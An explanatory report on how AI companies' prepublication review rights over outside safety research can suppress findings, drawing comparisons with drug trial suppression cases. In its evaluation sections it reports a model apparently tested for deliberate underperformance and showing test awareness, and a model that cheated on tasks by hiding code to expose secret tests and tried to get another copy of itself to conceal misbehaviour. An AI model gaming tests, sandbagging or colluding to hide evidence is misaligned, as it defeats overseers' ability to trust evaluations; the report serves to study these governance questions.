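# Company review of AI research before publication, and the risk of suppressed findings

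## Why outside researchers need AI companies, and what the companies ask in return

Prepublication review is a company's right to see outside researchers' work before they publish it. AI companies usually obtain this right by offering something the public cannot have, such as an unreleased model. In return, a university group, think tank or testing organisation agrees to show the company its report first. Some agreements require only this, while others also let the company delay the report, cut parts of it or block its publication.

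Researchers accept such terms because the most capable AI systems are private products. Anyone can question the released versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private how those models work inside, what the next versions can do, and most of what they know about how people use them. Researchers who want to check a company's safety claims therefore often need that company's help.

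### What the companies supply

Evaluation is the partnership that brings outsiders closest to the companies' secrets. A third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the company) tests a model or examines the company's safety practices. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

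Seeing a model's raw reasoning can change how researchers interpret a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. In 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning text that the model recognised a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% in comparison samples. A researcher who saw only the correct answers, which look reassuring, would have missed these signs.

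Evaluators seldom get all the access they could use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send questions and read the answers, grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access opens the whole model and lets evaluators retrain it. Companies often limit outsiders to black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests limited in time or access can miss a dangerous ability.

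Some evaluations cover a company rather than a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to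 deepen the arrangement over time.

Evaluators may accept money from AI companies as well as access to their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI stated in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on the result. METR is funded by donations but accepts free model use from companies it assesses.

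Economists and social scientists tend to need records of how people use AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list the data that only the companies hold: logs of users' exchanges with the models, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal test scores. In June, OpenAI (2026) gave researchers a way to study some of its usage data through its Economic Research Exchange. Each chosen project gets $25,000 for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and privacy-protected usage data, but not the conversations themselves. The suggested questions include which occupations AI is displacing and who fails to benefit from it. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, and they coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path".

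Grants and credits for independent work involve much less access than evaluation does. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year, for using models that are already public. This saves the researcher some computing costs but reveals no confidential information. The two kinds of arrangement can overlap, however. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let safety researchers apply to try forthcoming models, including o3-mini, on condition that they used them only for safety research and that OpenAI could end the access without notice.

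### What the researchers sign

Under a non-disclosure agreement, the company shows the researcher something private, and the researcher promises not to pass it on or use it for anything but the agreed work. How much this restricts the researcher depends on what the contract counts as confidential. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the company's products, finances and technology, as well as the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract itself. Under that wording, an evaluator's finding that an unreleased model deceives its users is confidential.

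Evaluators organize their work to keep these promises. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

A research agreement is the wider contract for a joint project. It settles who does the work, who pays, what data the researcher may see, what is due when, and who may use the results. It often contains a non-disclosure agreement or comes with one.

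Under the prepublication review clause in one of the OpenAI excerpts, the evaluator keeps the right to publish non-commercial research if the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has first given "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidentiality and check facts. Another, looser excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic publications whose results come from the publicly released version of a model. A researcher can therefore publish a finding once the model is released, but only if they can reproduce it on the public version, and most findings about a particular model would stop being useful before the two years were up.

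A company can use a review clause more narrowly than its wording allows. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with its judgements about risk, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. However, METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

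### What counts as a safety-relevant finding

A safety-relevant finding is a result that bears on whether an AI system harms or could harm people, or on whether its developer can keep it under control. Reassuring results count too, because a reader who sees only alarming results or only reassuring ones will misjudge the risk.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes dangerous behaviour by the model. On software tasks, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the task's secret tests. The cheating also prevented METR from reliably measuring the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. OpenAI also shared incidents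 with METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could not have learned of these incidents from the public product, so OpenAI had the power to keep them out of the report.

Research can be relevant to safety even when the model studied has no unusual abilities. Families have sued Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots, alleging that its addictive design encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to the bots. A study showing whether such attachments make vulnerable teenagers worse off would be relevant to safety. The best evidence would probably be months of usage records, which the company holds.

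### Who produces the research

Dependence on the companies would matter less if the influential work on safety came from elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues tried to measure where it comes from. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Using a keyword search and then a check with a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic. For most of the analysis they divided credit by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

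Across generative AI as a whole, the universities wrote more and the companies drew more attention:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

Google DeepMind alone, with 69,453 citations, outdrew the top four universities together. In safety and reliability research Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. (An appendix to the study gives lower adjusted totals, 3,140 papers and 1,272, but the universities lead by a similar ratio there.)

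The companies' safety work also concentrated on model alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', touched on high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction or forming relationships with chatbots, the subjects of the Character.ai lawsuits.

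Citations measure attention, and the companies' share would shrink if the sample included more than six American universities. But that share may also be too low, because the dataset seems to have missed an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's own website. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will also miss some work on harm. More importantly, a count of published papers cannot show whether a company never studied a missing topic or studied it and kept the results. Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial incentives, and they write that academic partnerships typically require corporate approval to publish, but they give no figures for how often companies refuse or delay approval.

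### Publishing without permission

A researcher who works only with a released model and has signed no special agreement can publish without asking the company. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on its public models, including work on their weaknesses, and contains no approval step. The policy is an older document whose sample wording still refers to GPT-3. In it, OpenAI asks researchers to report safety and security problems to the company immediately.

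The limits apply to what researchers may do before they have anything to publish. Every user accepts terms of use, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also permit research, model evaluation and benchmarking, but do not define the boundary between benchmarking and unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case. Users who break the rules can lose access, and recipients of research credits must follow the same rules.

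OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. The companies' rules did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (defeat their safeguards with crafted prompts), even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, a promise that good-faith testers will not face bans or lawsuits. Companies have since opened some outside testing on terms they set. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI started a public bounty programme for reports of abuse and safety risks in its products (OpenAI, 2026).

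Even a researcher with full permission to probe a public model would miss a lot. Charnock and colleagues note that a released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, that query limits can leave too little data for reliable statistics, and that a danger discovered after release has already reached the public. Researchers who want to know more therefore sign an agreement with the company to get further access.

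Some of the secrets an AI company has good reason to protect are also facts an outsider would need to judge the danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). A right meant to protect secrets may therefore also let the company decide what the public learns about risk.

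## Five rights a company can hold over a paper

Contracts use the word "review" for several different powers. Depending on the contract, a company may have the right to comment on a paper, delay it, redact parts of it, refuse to approve it, or drop out of the study without any announcement. Suppression means keeping a finding from the public because it is unwelcome, and a company can use these rights without doing that, for example to remove a password from a draft.

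An invented case shows how the rights differ. A university team is studying a chatbot company's logs of real conversations. On 1 March the team finds that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12% of long conversations, and it sends the company a finished draft the same day. The team plans to post the paper online as soon as its contract allows.

### Comment

A comment right lets the company read the draft and suggest changes, which the authors can refuse. With a 30-day comment period, the team can post its paper on 31 March with the 12% figure in it. Before then, the company might improve the paper by pointing out that the team counted some conversations twice. It might also ask the team to replace "dangerous" with "unhelpful", and the team could decline.

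Readers usually cannot tell whether a company has used any of these rights. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* (2024), a guide for the university's researchers, includes a sample contract that requires the paper to state that a government agency commissioned the work and does not necessarily share its conclusions. Readers would learn about the contract from that statement, but not about any changes the agency asked for.

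A right to comment becomes stronger if the authors have to wait for an answer. UIDP's *Contract Accord 3*, guidance from an association of universities and companies, recommends a limited review period and advises against letting a company block a paper by not responding. A small difference in wording can decide whether silence blocks a paper, as two of Iowa State University's sample clauses show. Both give the agency 30 days to comment. Under the first, the researchers may go ahead if the agency has not objected by then. The second also requires the agency's written consent, so the agency can stop the paper by not replying. The university accepts the first clause as a review and classes the second as a restriction. The first still carries some risk, because it leaves open what happens if the agency objects.

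Vague grounds for objection can have the same effect. In its call for proposals for the Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI says it will coordinate publication with researchers "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". The call, whose terms are preliminary, sets no time limit and does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. The two sides can check a disputed number against the data, but what counts as appropriate context is largely a matter of opinion. In the invented case, the company might want the paper to add that few people have such long conversations, or that its next model does better. Both points could be true and worth including. But if the team cannot publish until the company is satisfied with the context, the company has an approval right, even if the contract does not call it one.

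### Delay

A delay right lets the company hold back publication for a period, while the authors keep control of the content. If the contract allows a 60-day delay that the company can renew once, the team must wait until 30 April, or until 29 June if the company renews. By that second date, people have used the model for four months without the warning. If the company replaced the model in May, it can reply that the finding concerns a product nobody uses any more. Readers can't see how long the company had the draft unless the authors print the date the company received it.

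A delay right with no end date can become a veto. If the company can keep renewing the delay, or hold the paper "until review is complete", it can block publication indefinitely without ever refusing it. The start date matters too, because a company that can restart the delay period with each revised draft can add months over ordinary corrections. Under the University of Guelph's *Publication Policy*, a deferral can last up to 12 months, or 24 in special circumstances, counted only from when the sponsor receives the final report.

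### Redaction

A redaction right lets the company remove information specified in the contract, usually the company's non-public information. The authors make the final decision on everything else in the paper.

Suppose the contract lets the company review the draft for 30 days and strike out every figure derived from its logs. On 31 March the team publishes a paper reporting that the model "sometimes" gives dangerous advice in long conversations. The company has removed the 12% figure, the sample size and the conversation length at which the advice gets worse. "Sometimes" would also be accurate if it happened in one conversation in a million. Because the team rewrote the sentence instead of blacking out the number, readers won't notice that anything is missing. A redaction summary, a published statement of whether material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it, would alert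 them.

The strength of this right depends on the definition of confidential information. University rules generally protect information the company gave the researchers, not what the researchers found. Under Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011), researchers must delete confidential information that the sponsor supplied, but the sponsor may not "make or demand unilateral changes".

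That distinction works well for a chemical formula but less well for logs. The team did the counting, but the company supplied the conversations, so it could argue that the 12% is its own information in summary form. UIDP warns that treating research results as trade secrets is generally incompatible with a university's aim of publishing. But the OpenAI contract excerpt defines an evaluator's own work product as confidential, which settles the argument in the company's favor. If a contract with that definition also lets the company redact confidential information, the company can redact the findings themselves.

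Some evaluators limit in advance what developers can redact. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports before publication. Developers may not redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and SecureBio discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

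*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar terms for evaluators who work inside the companies. It cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The "commercially sensitive" category is hard to apply, because a finding such as a 12% rate of dangerous advice could drive customers away. That makes it both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and someone has to decide whether the company may remove it.

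### Approval

An approval right lets the company refuse publication of all or part of a work, and the company's decision is final. If the company in the invented case refuses, the team cannot publish on 31 March or later, and readers do not know that a paper was withheld. If it approves, readers cannot tell that the paper needed approval unless the authors disclose this.

The team may be able to get partly around a refusal. If its contract leaves it free to study the public chatbot, it can run its own long test conversations and publish the results. These could show that the model gives dangerous advice, but not how often real users receive it.

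Universities rarely grant approval rights. According to UIDP, some allow them in special circumstances, such as a threat to national security or public health, and others never do. When a university agrees, UIDP advises that the right should last only long enough for the company to deal with the problem. UIDP also notes that a company may want approval when its employees are co-authors. Journals commonly expect every author to agree to the final text, so one employee co-author might be able to hold up a paper even if the contract has no approval clause.

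A long clause can also give the company the right to approve one kind of publication and no other. One sample clause that Iowa State University classes as a harmless review gives the university final authority over the scope and content of its papers. But the same clause also requires the sponsor's written consent before anyone gives newspapers, radio or television information about the sponsor's experimental drugs. Under an equivalent clause, the team could publish the 12% in a journal but could not tell a reporter about it without the company's consent.

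### Silent exit

A silent exit is a participating company's right to leave a study before publication and not appear in it, without anyone disclosing the withdrawal.

This right matters most when a study compares several companies. Suppose the team has logs from four companies and finds dangerous advice in 2%, 3%, 4% and 12% of long conversations. The company with the 12% rate withdraws on 20 March. On 31 March the team publishes a study of the other three, with an average rate of 3% instead of the just over 5% for all four. Everything in the paper is true, but readers can't tell that a company is missing. If the study had covered only that company, withdrawing would have had the same effect as refusing approval, because the team would have had nothing to publish.

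METR gave companies this right for its *Frontier Risk Report* until they approved non-public information for inclusion. The report names four participants, and readers cannot tell from it whether a fifth started and left. A company can also use the right to influence the text, by offering to stay if the authors drop a paragraph.

Charnock and colleagues discuss a different kind of exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. In effect, the developer would hold an approval right, but readers would know that the assessment had taken place and could ask why no report had appeared.

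### What universities accept as normal

North American universities commonly let sponsors comment on papers and delay them briefly, and agree to delete a sponsor's own secrets. The University of Toronto's *Protection for Intellectual Freedom and Publication Rights* bars the university and its hospitals from any agreement that lets a sponsor "suppress or censor research results". For health-related research, the sponsor may see a manuscript before publication. The university must make "strenuous efforts" to keep the delay to 60 days, and the delay may never exceed four months from the day the sponsor receives the manuscript.

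The University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007), which covers all the university's research, allows longer delays, but only to protect the sponsor's intellectual property. A delay should normally last no more than 90 days and can never exceed six months.

In the hypothetical example, a 60-day delay renewed once would end on 29 June. That is two days before Toronto's four-month limit for health research, but well past the 60-day aim. Under the general policy, the company would have no obvious ground for a delay, because it cannot patent a rate of bad advice.

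Limits elsewhere vary widely. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* describes a template contract for state universities. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy bars sponsor vetoes and censorship. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Policy 56 Publication of SRC Results* allows long delays in exceptional circumstances.

| Rule | Usual limit | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
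| Harvard University | 30 days | 60 days, or more with the provost's approval |
| Ohio Attorney General | 30 days for review, then 60 for patents | Modest extensions by negotiation |
| University of Oregon | 60 days for comments and secrets | 90 days including patent screening |
| University of Toronto, health research | 60 days | 4 months |
| University of Toronto, all research | 90 days | 6 months |
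| Toronto Metropolitan University | 90 days | A year or longer |
| University of Guelph | 12 months | 24 months |

American universities also have a legal reason to resist stronger rights. US export controls restrict sharing certain technology with foreign nationals, including foreign students at American universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts research results the researchers are free to publish. A sponsor's review does not end the exemption if it is done only to protect patents and delays publication only temporarily, or if it is done only to catch proprietary information the sponsor supplied.

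The federal rule does not define "temporary" in days. Iowa State University sets the limit at 120 days, which the invented delay would just meet. The university also counts a consent requirement as a restriction, even if the researcher accepted it in a side agreement. A study of a chatbot's advice probably contains little controlled technology, so export law may not protect that paper, but the law helps explain why university contract offices resist approval clauses in general.

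University rules often protect students and research participants separately. Toronto's general policy bars sponsors from delaying a graduate student's thesis unless the graduate school's regulations permit it. Both Toronto documents also require contracts for research on human subjects to let researchers disclose results to participants, ethics boards and regulators when participants' health requires it. Researchers could therefore give a warning while publication was delayed. It is less clear whether people whose conversations are in a company's logs would count as participants in the university's study.

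### Why patents justify a short delay

A patent protects only a new invention, and an invention may no longer count as new once it has been published. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Publication Provisions in Research Agreements* (2001) explains that US law gives an inventor twelve months after publication to file an application. Canada and Japan now allow a year too, so its claim that other countries allow no such period is too sweeping, but European patent law allows almost none. A company that first learned of an invention from a published paper could therefore already have lost its European patent rights. A conference talk can also count as publication, which is why many review clauses cover talks.

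A short delay solves this problem by giving the company time to read the draft, spot the invention and file its application before publication can defeat it. *Funders must not control research*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), argues that patent filing is the only good reason for a delay and that 60 days is enough. Guidance from the National Academies Press gives a combined period for review and filing of generally less than 120 days. Trade secrets have to be deleted from the paper instead, because a secret is no safer to publish after 60 days than before.

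If the team's paper also described a new method for detecting dangerous advice, and the company had rights to that method, the company could fairly ask for time to file a patent application. The team could publish the 12% figure separately in the meantime, because the figure is not an invention.

### Hard cases

Sometimes a company promises to use less power than its contract gives it, as OpenAI did in an informal understanding with METR over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. OpenAI held an approval right, but METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. METR had already evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on similar terms in November 2025. The promise is good evidence of how OpenAI meant to use its right, but the contract would still allow a refusal if the people who made the promise left or a finding was damaging enough to make the company reconsider.

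A company keeps a right even if it has never used it. If it has approved all 50 papers it has received, a refusal of the next one looks less likely, but perhaps none of the 50 contained anything unwelcome. Outsiders would also need a list of every draft the company received to confirm the record, because refused papers are not published. But a right with a deadline lapses if unused, so a company that lets a 30-day comment period pass has no further say over that paper.

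A right to end access after publication is not one of the five, since the 12% figure is already public and the authors made the final decision about it. But this right gives the company control over the team's next paper. Without the logs, the team cannot test whether a newer model does better, or redo its analysis if a critic questions the result. The University of Toronto requires contracts to let researchers keep a copy of data gathered at their own site, but that rule might not cover a company's logs, which come from the company's servers.

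The same power can stop a paper if the company uses it earlier. If the company had cut off the logs on 20 February, before the team finished counting, the team would have had no 12% figure to publish, and the company would not have needed any of the five rights. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before an assessment begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the evaluators start finding problems.

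## How drug sponsors delayed, shaped and withheld trial results

University policies forbid most approval rights, but universities can still sign contracts that break their own policies. Medicine is the field where outsiders have checked how much control funders have over publication. A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients, and its sponsor is the company or other body that funds it and is responsible for it. Drug companies fund about 70% of drug trials in the United States. Researchers have surveyed the universities that sign the contracts, read the trial plans, and compared what journals published with what companies had to report to the government.

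### What the contracts allowed

*A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements* (Schulman, Seils and colleagues, 2002) reports interviews with officials at 108 of the 122 American medical schools, held in the winter of 2001 to 2002. The researchers asked about contracts for multicentre trials, which run at many hospitals at once. The median school had signed 103 such contracts in the previous year. The researchers compared the contracts with a medical journal editors' committee's newly revised guidelines on trial design, access to data and control over publication.

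At the median medical school, only 1% of contracts with industry sponsors gave a multicentre report's authors access to all of the trial's data. About 40% addressed who controlled the text of the paper, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence*. KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies* quoted Schulman as saying of the medical schools that "they feel almost powerless in these contracts".

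A researcher with an unlimited right to publish could still be unable to report what a trial found, because of limited access to the data. Most contracts let researchers see the records of their own hospital's patients, but one hospital rarely enrols enough patients to give a meaningful result, and only the sponsor had the rest of the data. Schools that coordinated a whole trial had full access more often, in half of their contracts.

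A contract can fail to guarantee publication without letting the sponsor forbid it. In 2004 Michelle Mello and colleagues asked medical school administrators which terms they would accept, and 107 of 122 schools took part. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reports that 93% would not let a sponsor decide that results should stay unpublished, and 89% would not let it revise the researchers' manuscript, but 96% would let it review the manuscript for a limited time. In the terms used above, most schools accepted comment rights and short delay rights but refused approval rights.

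They agreed much less about other kinds of control. Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* reported these answers:

| Term in the contract | Would allow | Would not allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drafts the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor adds its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers may not share data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

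Of the administrators, 80% would let the sponsor own the data. They split almost evenly between yes, no and unsure on whether the sponsor could hold the data and release only portions to the researchers. A sponsor with these powers has little need for an approval right. If its staff write the first draft from data that only they have seen in full, they choose which results to emphasize, and the academic authors may have no way to notice what the draft leaves out.

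Mello's team worried that companies would take their trials to the most permissive schools. Robert Freedman, the incoming editor of the American Journal of Psychiatry, found the survey reassuring because most schools applied similar standards. He was more concerned about commercial research firms, which run trials for a fee and have no trustees to set contract policy. The survey did not cover those firms, which were taking a growing share of the work. The survey also relied on what administrators said they would refuse, and most of them reported pressure to compromise to win funding.

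*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined protocols, the detailed plans that trial organisers submit to an ethics committee before a trial starts. The files of six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada from 2000 to 2003 contained 647 protocols for randomised trials with company involvement. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could reject a manuscript or at least review it before publication. Only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers.

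The 86% figure combines approval rights with review rights, so it doesn't show how common approval rights were. The team had meant to count the two separately, but the wording of the protocols was too ambiguous. An older, smaller study gives a better idea. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read 88 Danish protocols, half from 1994 and 1995 and half from 2004, and judged that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

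Readers of the resulting papers seldom learned about these agreements. Kasenda's team found journal articles for 240 of the trials in which the company could reject or review manuscripts, and 177 of those articles did not mention the agreement. In another 18, the authors' statement suggested that the company had no such right. Two-thirds of all the articles the team found had at least one company employee as a co-author, which gave companies a less formal way to influence the text.

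The researchers did not ask anyone whether a company had used its rights. For that, the best evidence comes from disputes that became public.

### Betty Dong and Synthroid

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid hormone pill Synthroid, hired Betty Dong to compare it with three cheaper versions. Dong was a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Her contract barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent, although university policy did not allow such a term.

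Dong finished the study at the end of 1990. She found the four pills equivalent, so most patients could switch to a cheaper one. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, spent the next four years attacking the study. The company objected to the selection of patients, the reliability of the blood tests and the statistics, and questioned whether patients had taken their pills as instructed. UCSF investigated the complaints and found only minor problems.

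The medical journal JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994, after peer review. Dong withdrew it in January 1995, less than two weeks before it was due to appear. Boots had threatened to sue, and the university's lawyers had told her that she would have to defend herself. Meanwhile, a Boots team published its own analysis of her data in another journal and reached the opposite conclusion.

The Wall Street Journal reported the affair in April 1996. Later that year, Synthroid's new owner, Knoll, dropped its opposition to publication under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had her results. Knoll eventually agreed to pay more than $100 million to settle claims that patients, insurers and states had overpaid for the drug.

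Boots did have a scientific case. Only 22 patients completed the study, small changes in thyroid hormone dose can matter, and specialists argued for years afterwards about how to test whether such pills are interchangeable. But Boots could have made all these points in a letter to JAMA, where readers could have weighed them against the paper.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients with thalassaemia. Treatment for this inherited blood disease involves regular transfusions. In 1993 she signed a contract with the drug's manufacturer, Apotex, for a randomised trial. The contract let Apotex keep the data confidential until a year after the trial ended.

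By early 1996 Olivieri had concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, but Apotex disagreed. The hospital's ethics committee told her to inform the patients. In May 1996 Apotex ended the Toronto trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed her concerns. She told patients and regulators anyway. In 1997 she identified a second possible danger, worsening liver damage, and the New England Journal of Medicine published her findings in August 1998.

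Apotex argued that Olivieri's data did not support her conclusions, and some other specialists who had used deferiprone also disputed the liver finding. European regulators approved the drug in 1999 and US regulators in 2011, but only for patients whom the standard treatment did not suit. Olivieri may therefore have overestimated the danger. Even if she did, she had a duty to warn patients taking the drug, because they needed to know that the doctor running the trial had doubts about it.

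The dispute damaged her career for years. The hospital removed her as head of a programme in January 1999, but partly reversed the decision within weeks. In 2001 an independent inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that the hospital and the university had failed to support her. After this case, the University of Toronto barred contracts that let a sponsor suppress results and required that researchers be free to warn participants.

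### The Remune trial

Remune was an experimental vaccine for people who already had HIV. Its maker, Immune Response, sponsored a trial led by James Kahn of UCSF and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard, with about 2,500 patients. In 1999 the organisers stopped it early because patients on the vaccine were doing no better than the others.

The company wanted the paper to include its own analysis of a subgroup of about 250 patients, in whom the vaccine seemed to reduce the amount of virus. The company's scientific objection was that the paper would miss a real effect without that analysis. The researchers refused to include it. A large trial contains many possible subgroups, and someone who searches enough of them will usually find one in which a useless treatment seems to work.

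Immune Response demanded that the researchers not publish, and it withheld part of the data to make publication harder. In September 2000 it began a $7 million legal action against the researchers' university. JAMA published the paper without the withheld data that November, about a year and a half after the trial stopped.

UCSF had left Dong to defend herself five years earlier, but this time it filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract let the researchers publish. The legal dispute ended after that. The company had no clear right to approve the paper, but its control of the data made the paper less complete.

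All three disputes became public because the researchers resisted. Outsiders would probably never hear about a researcher who gave up at the first objection, so these cases cannot show how often sponsors blocked or delayed a paper.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

Researchers need a complete list of trials to measure how much is missing from the journals. The FDA has such a list for drugs, but there is no equivalent for AI safety research. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and later submit the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The company therefore can't hide a disappointing trial from the agency or change the trial's main question after seeing the results.

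Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files as the full record in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. The team collected the agency's reviews of trials for 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. Some reviews came from the FDA's website and others from colleagues who had made freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials that compared an approved dose of a drug with a placebo, in 12,564 patients overall. The team then searched for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they wrote to the company, finally by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished.

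The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. In a positive trial, the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure the company had chosen in advance. Questionable trials included those in which the drug failed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

The published literature looked much more positive than this. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that Turner's team judged to convey a positive result, and published only three as not positive. The table shows the combined effect of withholding some trials and presenting others as positive.

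| | Positive | Not positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 trials, as the FDA judged them | 38 | 36 | 51% |
| The 51 published trials, as the FDA judged them | 37 | 14 | 73% |
| The 51 published trials, as the journals presented them | 48 | 3 | 94% |

Withholding trials and presenting failed ones as successes distorted the record more together than either would have alone. If every published article had matched the FDA's judgement, readers would have seen about three successes for every failure. If journals had published all 74 trials but presented the same 11 as successes, 66% would have looked positive. With both practices, a doctor who read every article would have found 48 successes and 3 failures, although the FDA had judged the 74 trials to be split almost evenly.

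All 11 recast trials missed their primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two placed it behind a more favourable one. All 11 articles presented a different, positive result as if it had been the main one.

Switching outcomes in this way can make a useless drug look effective, because a team that picks its main measure after seeing the results can choose one that improved by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. If a drug does nothing and a trial tracks ten unrelated measures, the probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures of depression overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

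The FDA had called six of these 11 trials questionable and five negative. The six questionable cases are more defensible, because in those the authors were presenting mixed results favorably. Turner's team found that the link between a trial's result and its publication remained significant when they excluded the questionable trials.

They also measured how much better the drugs looked in print. Their measure, Hedges's g, is the difference between the average result on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores (the standard deviation):

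g = (average improvement on drug − average improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

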